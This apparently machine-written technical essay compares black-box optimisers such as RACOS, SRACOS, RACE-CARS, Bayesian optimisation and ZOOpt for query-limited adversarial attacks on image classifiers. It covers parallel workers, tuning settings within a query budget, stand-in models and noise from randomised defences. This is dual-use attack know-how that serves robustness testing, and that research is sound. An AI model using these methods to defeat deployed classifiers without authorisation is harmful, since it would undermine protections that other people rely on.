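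Thompson sampling selects points without needing made-up scores. Each worker draws one random function from the posterior and queries the point where that function is highest. If the workers in the example could query only 0.6 or 0.5, about one in five would query 0.5, because about one in five random functions is higher there. The workers' queries spread out most where the model is least certain.

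These methods also work asynchronously. Klein, Tiao and colleagues (2020) combined a Gaussian process that accounts for evaluations still running with a scheme that gives promising candidates more computing time. They reported substantial speed-ups over the leading methods in tuning and designing neural networks. A tester could apply this scheme to a simulator that can run at low accuracy first, but a classifier usually has no version of a query that needs less computation.

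### One controller or many

Spreading out the candidates does not help if the optimiser cannot produce them fast enough. Becker and Bischl compared three versions of Bayesian optimisation for tuning a boosted-tree model with nine settings, using 448 workers and ten minutes per run. The first sent out synchronous batches of 44 candidates, and each candidate used ten workers. The second had a central controller that gave each worker a new candidate as soon as the worker was free. The third was decentralised, so every worker read the shared results, fitted its own model and chose its next candidate. All three used random forests instead of Gaussian processes. The table gives the number of evaluations, averaged over five runs.

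| Dataset | Average evaluation time | Synchronous batches | Central controller | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit-g | 0.5 to 0.7 seconds | 502 | 545 | 15,796 |
| adult | 11 to 15 seconds | 370 | 500 | 9,728 |
| KDDCup09 | 23 to 30 seconds | 132 | 526 | 6,520 |
| airlines | 158 to 286 seconds | 97 | 334 | 494 |

The central controller finished about the same number of evaluations on the first three datasets, although jobs on KDDCup09 took more than 40 times as long as those on credit-g. It needed a little over a second to choose each candidate, so it could supply only about 500 in ten minutes, and most workers were idle. A controller has to produce a candidate every 1.6 milliseconds to keep 448 workers busy with 0.7-second jobs. A central RACOS program could perhaps be just fast enough.

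Decentralising kept the workers busy, but on the credit-g dataset they spent 19 times as long fitting models as evaluating candidates. Without model fitting, the same workers could have completed about 380,000 evaluations instead of 15,796. The break-even problem applies here too, because fitting a model to thousands of results is a poor use of time when an evaluation takes less than a second. On the airlines dataset, by contrast, the workers spent 99% of their time on evaluations.

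The additional evaluations also improved the final result very little. The decentralised version had the lowest average error on all four datasets, but only by up to 0.8 percentage points on credit-g and by less than 0.1 points on the others. Its advantage was mainly that it reached a given error sooner, which is useful in adversarial testing. However, the experiment tuned a model with nine settings, which is much easier than attacking a defended classifier.

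mlr-org's *Asynchronous Optimization Runtime Benchmarks* ran a similar test with 1,280 workers for 30 minutes. Choosing candidates took less than 4% of the workers' time, because the average evaluation lasted minutes. Bayesian optimisation tested 10,909 configurations and random search 32,778, and both ended with the same score to four decimal places. The workers were equally busy in both searches, so Bayesian optimisation must have chosen configurations that took longer to evaluate. The basic formula for elapsed time misses this effect, because it assumes that evaluation time doesn't depend on the optimiser.

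### Making the Gaussian process cheaper

Bayesian optimisation can also use a sparse Gaussian process, which summarises the data from $n$ queries with a smaller set of $m$ reference points. This reduces the number of operations needed to fit the model from about $n^3/3$ to roughly $nm^2$. With 10,000 queries and 500 reference points, a fit takes 2.5 billion operations instead of 330 billion, and the largest table takes 40 MB instead of 800 MB. But the model loses detail between the reference points, which could hurt the search near the best candidates, where accurate predictions matter most.

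Libraries such as GPyTorch run the calculations on graphics processors. They can replace the factorisation with repeated multiplications of the covariance table by a list of numbers. Each multiplication takes about $2n^2$ operations. If 100 multiplications give a good enough answer, a fit to 10,000 queries takes 20 billion operations, about a seventeenth as many as the exact factorisation, and the processor can perform many of them at once. Noise-free data can require more multiplications, because nearby candidates make the equations involving the covariance table hard to solve accurately.

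A simpler option is to discard old results, as Doumont and colleagues did when they fitted only the latest 100 queries. The computation per query is then nearly constant. Storing so few points also makes the search resemble SRACOS more closely, although, unlike SRACOS, it still uses the size of each score as well as the order.

Together, these methods mean that cubic running time is no longer a reason to avoid Bayesian optimisation with thousands of queries. It still takes more computing time per query than RACOS, because it has to fit a model and maximise an acquisition function. If choosing each candidate takes 50 milliseconds and classifying it takes 10, Bayesian optimisation has to use less than a fifth as many queries as RACOS to finish first.

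### What parallel running costs in queries

Random search can run in parallel without any loss if it draws each candidate independently. Dive into Deep Learning's *Asynchronous Random Search* therefore describes its speed-up as linear, and adds that methods which learn from earlier results are harder to parallelise. Gradient estimation is nearly as easy to parallelise as random search, because the pairs of queries within a step are independent. With 50 pairs per step, 100 workers can evaluate a whole step at once without any extra queries.

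*Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a review, describes an evolution strategy that estimates gradients and trained a simulated humanoid to a reward of 6,000 in ten minutes on 1,440 cores. Each worker sent only single numbers, because the other workers could regenerate its random changes. According to the review, SRACOS runs in parallel in much the same way, but uses boxes instead of random changes around one point.

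The batch version of RACOS draws 100 candidates before it learns from any of them, so evaluating them on 100 workers requires no extra queries. It wastes the same queries on one processor, because it still waits for the whole batch. SRACOS normally uses each result immediately, so it loses more query efficiency when evaluations run in parallel.

Bayesian optimisation can choose new queries while earlier ones are still being scored. In a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the variance does not depend on the scores, so the search can calculate how much a pending query will reduce uncertainty before its score arrives. Only the predicted mean is out of date. With ten workers and 200 queries, each choice lacks at most nine results, which should be a small loss once the search has a few dozen. With 100 workers, the search sends out half its budget before the first score comes back, so it can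 do little more than spread those 100 queries evenly.

Often the tester can avoid these losses by running searches for different images at the same time. A robustness test usually covers hundreds or thousands of images, and each needs its own search. The program can take one query at a time from each search and run queries for different images through the classifier as a single batch. This keeps the hardware busy, and each search can still use all of its earlier results to choose its next query. Running one search on many workers makes sense mainly when there is a single system to test and each evaluation is slow, as with a simulated car.

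Running queries in parallel doesn't help when the budget limits the number of queries instead of the time. If a service allows 1,000 queries per input, ten workers use them up sooner and less effectively. When one query succeeds, up to nine others may still be running, and those are wasted. Nine queries are less than 1% of a budget of 1,000, but they nearly double the number used by an attack that would have succeeded after 11. If the service limits queries per minute, extra workers don't save time either. The computing time of Bayesian optimisation matters least in this case, because the optimiser can fit its model while it waits to send the next query.

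## Settings, tuning and noisy answers

Published query counts depend on settings that researchers chose before the search began. A tester with an unfamiliar system has to choose these settings too, usually without knowing which will work, and every trial run on that system uses queries.

### ZOOpt and its defaults

ZOOpt, an open-source Python toolbox from the group that developed RACOS, is meant to remove most of the work of choosing settings. The user writes an objective function, lists the variables with their limits, and sets the budget. According to *ZOOpt*, the program can choose the other settings for a range of problems.

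The program has about 30 settings in all, and besides the budget, four of them determine how its default method, SRACOS, searches.

| Setting | RACOS as published | ZOOpt default |
|---|---|---|
| Points kept | 100 | automatic |
| Good points among them | 1 | automatic |
| Share of new points drawn from the box | 95% | 99% |
| Coordinates left free | 1 | 1 below 50 variables, 3 up to 1,000, 5 above |

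An example in the ZOOpt manual uses 22 points, two of them good, for a budget of 20,000 queries. On the 588-variable grid for CIFAR-10, the defaults let a new candidate differ from a good one in three variables. Only about 10 of 1,000 queries go to random points from the whole space.

For the settings in the last two rows, the ZOOpt manual recommends starting with fewer free coordinates, especially if the budget is large, and drawing 10% or 20% of points from the whole space if the objective has no overall trend. Neither change suits a short image attack. With 1,000 queries and one free coordinate, the search could change each of 588 variables fewer than twice on average, even if every query were an improvement. Drawing 20% from the whole space would use 200 queries on random perturbations, when the initial points have already shown whether those work.

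The user also has to describe the search space, which the claim that only the budget needs setting leaves out. For whole-number variables, this includes specifying whether the values are ordered, and ZOOpt assumes by default that they aren't. If a perturbation is measured in brightness steps from −10 to 10, the values are ordered, but without that setting ZOOpt treats 3 as no closer to 4 than to −10.

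The user should also set a stopping value, because the search otherwise keeps lowering the loss after it has succeeded. A stopping value of zero would be too strict for the logarithmic loss, which can still be slightly positive when an attack succeeds. A simple fix is for the objective function to return a very low number whenever the model predicts the target class.

The main example on the ZOOpt code page allows 100 evaluations per variable, which would be 58,800 queries for the CIFAR-10 grid. Defaults that work with that many queries may not work with 1,000. The release notes list fixes for bugs that could produce terrible results, so comparisons that used an old version may be unreliable.

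RACOS's developers have not always used the same settings. In *Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization with Value Suppression*, Wang, Qian and Yu (2018) used SRACOS to train controllers for eight simulated tasks. Depending on the task, they kept 20 or 50 bad points and two to six good ones, and left one to four coordinates free. On four of the tasks, the number of free coordinates differs from what ZOOpt's current rule would give.

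### How often RACE-CARS should shrink

RACE-CARS adds two settings to SRACOS: the factor by which it shrinks the search region and the probability of shrinking at each step. Han and colleagues think it is unrealistic to aim for a method that needs no tuning, and they tested both settings on the Ackley function. In the main test, each reduction shortened the sides of the region by 5%, and the budget was 30 evaluations per variable. The table gives the average final value over five runs, where lower is better.

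| Probability of shrinking | 50 variables | 100 variables | 200 variables | 500 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 0.004 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.010 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.020 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.030 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

A poorly chosen shrinking probability can be worse than not shrinking at all. A probability of 0.030 gave the best result in the table with 50 variables and the worst with 500. Han and colleagues conclude that the best probability is inversely proportional to the number of variables.

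However, the budget in this test also grew with the number of variables, so the results fit a rule based on the number of reductions per run equally well. The best settings all produced roughly 40 to 60 reductions. Han and colleagues' main experiments on synthetic functions used 100 evaluations per variable and again made about 50 reductions, which suggests that the number per run is what matters. The two rules lead to different settings for an image attack. With 588 variables and 1,000 queries, the published rule gives about three reductions, which would leave RACE-CARS almost identical to SRACOS. Fifty reductions would shrink the sides to 8% of their original length, perhaps before the search had found the right region.

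A second test varied the range of each variable from ±1 to ±25. The best total amount of shrinking hardly depended on the number of variables, but it increased with the range. All these tests used one synthetic function, so their results are only a starting point for tuning.

### Choices in Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation has at least as many settings, but it can learn some of them from earlier queries. The table shows the settings used in the BayesOpt attack by Ru and colleagues.

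| Setting | Choice | Learned during the search? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Matérn-5/2 | no |
| Length scales | maximum likelihood, every 5 queries | yes |
| Pixel grid | highest marginal likelihood, every 40 queries | in one version |
| Grouping of variables | best of 20 random groupings, every 40 queries | in one version |
| Number of groups | 12, or 27 for ImageNet | no |
| Acquisition rule | upper confidence bound, multiplier 2 | no |

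The kernel is rarely hard to choose. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) also uses the Matérn-5/2 kernel, with a prior mean of zero. Its attack searches over the parameters of a noise pattern instead of pixels, which keeps the number of variables small enough for an ordinary Gaussian process.

The length scales need more care, because Xu and colleagues found that the starting value alone can determine whether the search works in high dimensions. A tester who accepts a library's defaults may therefore get a much weaker search than the published one. A prior that favours longer length scales as the number of variables grows is safer than a fixed starting value.

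The initial random points use part of the query budget, and the algorithm in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* counts them from the start. Twenty initial points are 2% of a budget of 1,000 but 10% of a budget of 200. The refit schedule mainly affects computing time, since refitting more often requires no extra queries. Refitting every five queries means 200 fits in a run of 1,000.

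The pixel grid has no good fixed size. In Ru and colleagues' tests, the best size varied with both the picture and the target class. For one aeroplane picture, the 8 × 8 × 3 grid needed the fewest queries for two of four target classes, and other sizes needed fewer for the other two. The test used only five pictures, so some of this variation may be chance, but the results give little reason to expect one grid size to suit a whole test set.

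### Trial runs use the same budget

Someone with enough computing time can usually tune an ordinary optimiser by running it several times with different settings and keeping the best ones. In a black-box test, those trial runs also query the target.

Suppose a tester may make 1,000 queries for one picture and wants to compare five grid sizes. Five trials of 200 queries use all 1,000, leaving none for a full search with the best grid, although any of the trials may find an adversarial input. In Ru and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the additive version succeeded in 87% of attempts within 1,000 queries, with a median of 154 among the successes. A single trial of 200 queries with those settings would therefore have succeeded at least 43% of the time. But if the other four settings contributed nothing, the tester could have lost up to half of the successes that a full search would have found.

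Trials of 50 queries would leave 750 for the main search, but they would favour settings that make fast early progress. A search that explores more at first may look worse after 50 queries but do better after 1,000.

If the budget applies to each picture separately, the tester can tune on a few pictures and use the result on the rest. Trying five settings on 20 pictures, with 1,000 queries per run, takes 100,000 queries. That adds 100 queries per picture over a test set of 1,000, and the reported query count should include them. Twenty pictures are also too few to choose a setting reliably. If two settings have the same true success rate of 60%, their measured rates will typically differ by about 15 percentage points by chance.

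Bayesian optimisation can test a different grid or length scale on old results, but RACOS has no comparable check. If RACOS has run with one free coordinate, its results don't show which points it would have queried with five. Ru and colleagues note that other attacks could use their way of choosing the grid, but would first have to build a statistical model. Even a Gaussian process's marginal likelihood doesn't show whether a multiplier of 2 or 3 would have found an adversarial input sooner.

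Differences in tuning also affect published rankings. Ru and colleagues ran the competing attacks with recommended settings, while one version of their own attack adjusted its grid to each picture. They report that finding a good grid by trial and error is highly inefficient, so automatic adjustment is a real advantage of their method, but it means the comparison measures tuning as well as the optimisers.

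### Tuning on a stand-in model

A tester can avoid trial queries by tuning on a stand-in, a similar model that runs on the tester's own computer. The settings most likely to transfer are those that depend on the search space and budget, such as the number of free coordinates, the number of points kept, the frequency of shrinking, the exploration multiplier and the number of initial points. The stand-in test should use the same variables, perturbation limit, query budget and type of feedback as the real one.

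Han and colleagues' language-model experiment gives some support for this, because the settings they adjusted on one dataset also worked on the other three. But all four tasks used the same language model, so the experiment doesn't show whether settings transfer between models.

Transfer attacks, which build an input on one network and use it against another, are a closer parallel. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* strengthens such inputs by increasing the disturbance in one layer of the first network. It chooses that layer using the first network alone, without testing candidates on the target.

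Settings that describe the target's loss are less likely to transfer. Length scales, the noise level and the best grid for a particular picture can differ between two classifiers with similar accuracy. Cheng and colleagues had to fit the weight of their surrogate to each target because ImageNet classifiers differed too much from one another. Length scales from a stand-in are therefore better used as a prior, which the target's answers can correct, than as fixed values.

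Attacks and settings chosen on an undefended stand-in can fail to transfer to a defended network. Square Attack led on undefended networks but lost that lead on adversarially trained ones, so a tester who compared attacks on an undefended stand-in would have chosen the wrong one.

### When the answers vary

Some systems give different answers to the same input. A defence may add random noise to each picture before classifying it, and a simulator may start each run from a slightly different state. If the answers vary independently with standard deviation $s$, the average of $r$ repeats has standard deviation $s/\sqrt r$, so halving that deviation takes four times as many queries.

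In the cat picture example, candidates A and B have losses of 0.62 and 0.08. The table shows how often normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would put them in the wrong order, and how many candidates a budget of 1,000 queries allows.

| Repeats per candidate | Noise in the average | Wrong order | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 22% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 6% | 250 |
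| 10 | 0.16 | 0.8% | 100 |

Repeating every query ten times almost eliminates the error but leaves enough queries to test only 100 candidates. Most of the repeats go to candidates that the search would have rejected anyway.

Random answers also make success harder to define. If each of 1,000 candidates has a 0.5% chance of getting a wrong answer by luck, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. A tester should therefore retest an apparent adversarial input several times and report how often it works. Otherwise the success rate will make a randomised defence look weaker than it is.

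### How a lucky answer holds the search

Han and colleagues state that classification-based search is less sensitive to noise than methods that fit the objective function. This is plausible because RACOS uses only the order of the losses, so errors that leave the order unchanged have no effect. If a noisy query returns 50 for a bad candidate whose true loss is 2, RACOS still labels it bad. A Gaussian process fitted to that value would make poor predictions nearby.

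An error that makes a loss look too low is much more harmful than one that makes it look too high, because SRACOS keeps its best point until another gets a lower measured loss. Suppose the search has tried 500 candidates with a true loss of 1.6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest measured loss will be about 1.0. A new candidate with a true loss of 1.4 is better than all of them, but it has only a 2.3% chance of measuring below 1.0. Until that happens, SRACOS with one good point draws nearly all its candidates around a point that is no better than the other 499.

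RACOS's small steps make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues tested SRACOS on the Sphere function with 100 variables and noise with a standard deviation of 1. If each variable runs from −1 to 1, as in ZOOpt's *Optimize a Noisy Function*, moving a randomly placed variable to its ideal value lowers the function's value by 0.37 on average. The noise's standard deviation is almost three times that, so the noise often hides whether a change to one variable has helped.

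The evidence for low sensitivity to noise is weak. Han and colleagues cite *ZOOpt* for it, but *ZOOpt* reports no experiments with noise and warns that noise greatly affects derivative-free methods. Han and colleagues also added jumps to four standard functions by raising their values by up to 1 inside 250 small balls placed at random. They found that SRACOS and RACE-CARS were almost unaffected, while the other methods did worse. But in the 50-dimensional space they used, the balls together cover less than one part in $10^{60}$ of the volume. The searches almost certainly never entered one, so the test can't show how any of the methods handle jumps.

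Square Attack, a random search, also compares each new loss with the lowest so far, so a loss that noise has made too low can cause it to reject real improvements in the same way. Estimating a gradient by central differences divides the error by the step size. With noise of 0.01 and a step of 0.001, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 7. Larger steps reduce that error but make the estimate less local.

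### Value suppression and threshold selection

Wang and colleagues introduced value suppression, which repeats queries only when the search seems stuck. With their settings, it waits until the good points have stayed the same for 500 iterations, then queries each one another 100 times and replaces its recorded loss with the average of the old value and the new mean. At the end, it returns the best of the points it has measured repeatedly, so a single lucky answer cannot decide the result.

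In the example above, the false best point has a recorded loss of 1.0 and a true loss of 1.6, so its new value is about 1.3. The better candidate, with a true loss of 1.4, now has a 31% chance of replacing it, up from 2.3%.

Threshold selection instead accepts a new candidate only if its loss is lower than the old candidate's by a set margin. This prevents some false improvements, but a candidate accepted because noise made its loss look low is even harder to replace. Some versions therefore query both candidates again at each comparison. ZOOpt offers threshold selection only for choosing subsets, so it is not available for a SRACOS search over pixel values.

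Wang and colleagues compared these methods over 200,000 evaluations, with ten runs each. The table gives the average true value of the returned point, where lower is better. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on Ackley and 1 on Sphere.

| Method | Ackley, 100 variables | Ackley, 1,000 variables | Sphere, 100 variables | Sphere, 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value suppression, five good points | 0.93 | 3.82 | 4.17 | 72 |
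| Value suppression, one good point | 2.43 | 3.90 | 7.41 | 105 |
| Ten repeats of every query | 1.32 | 3.93 | 6.53 | 82 |
| No correction, five good points | 2.95 | 3.96 | 8.74 | 97 |
| No correction, one good point | 3.69 | 3.99 | 15.4 | 173 |
| Threshold selection | 3.75 | 4.01 | 24.9 | 294 |

Value suppression with five good points did best on all four problems, but part of its lead comes from the number of good points. With one good point, it did worse than ten repeats on three of the four. Keeping five good points helps even without correction, because SRACOS picks one of them at random for each box, so a false best point affects only some of the draws. Increasing the number of good points needs no extra queries and is the easiest change for a tester to make.

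Even value suppression, the best method, did poorly on Sphere. After 200,000 evaluations it reached a value of 4.17, slightly worse than the 4 obtained by setting all 100 variables to zero. This is strong evidence that SRACOS is not naturally robust to noise.

With 20,000 evaluations on the eight control tasks, value suppression had the highest average reward or one not significantly different from the highest. On the lunar lander task, it earned 80 points, compared with −21 for ten repeats and −188 without correction. Waiting 100 or 1,000 iterations instead of 500 made little difference on most tasks.

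These budgets are much larger than those of many adversarial tests. With the published settings and five good points, the first suppression can start only after 500 queries and then uses 500 more, so a budget of 1,000 would leave none for a better candidate. A tester would have to reduce both the iterations and the repeats, for example to 50 and 10, but Wang and colleagues did not test so few repeats.

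### Noise in a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process handles noise through the variance $v$ in its prediction formulas. As SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Optimization in Machine Learning* explain, a model without $v$ has no uncertainty at points already queried, so it has to pass exactly through every answer, including those that noise made look better than they are.

Suppose two neighbouring candidates, at $z=0.80$ and $z=0.82$, have nearly the same true score, but noise makes the answers 1.0 and 0.5. With a squared exponential kernel of length scale 0.2 and unit variance, a model without a noise term fits a steep slope through both answers and predicts a score of −1.36 at $z=0.90$. With a noise variance of $v=0.25$ (a standard deviation of 0.5), the model averages the two answers instead of fitting the difference between them, and predicts 0.56.

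With this model, querying ten candidates within a small fraction of a length scale of one another therefore reduces the noise almost as much as querying one candidate ten times, and it also tests ten different perturbations. SRACOS cannot combine answers from neighbouring points because it records a separate loss for each point.

Expected improvement, as an acquisition function, also needs a correction because it normally compares a candidate with the best score so far, which may be high only by chance. Using the highest predicted mean among the queried points instead reduces this error. The upper confidence bound avoids the problem because it does not use the best observed score.

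The search can estimate $v$ along with the length scales by maximising the marginal likelihood. With few queries, this may not separate noise from real variation in the score, so a tester who can spare 10 or 20 queries might repeat one input to measure the noise directly. The standard model assumes that the noise is normal and equally strong everywhere. A randomised defence may break that assumption, for instance if its answers vary more for pictures near the boundary between two classes.

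None of these experiments compares SRACOS with a Gaussian process that has a suitable noise term, so they don't show which family is more sensitive to noise. The Gaussian process has the better mechanism for handling small random errors throughout a search, provided its length scales are reasonable. RACOS is safer against occasional answers that are far worse than the true value, because it ignores how bad they are.
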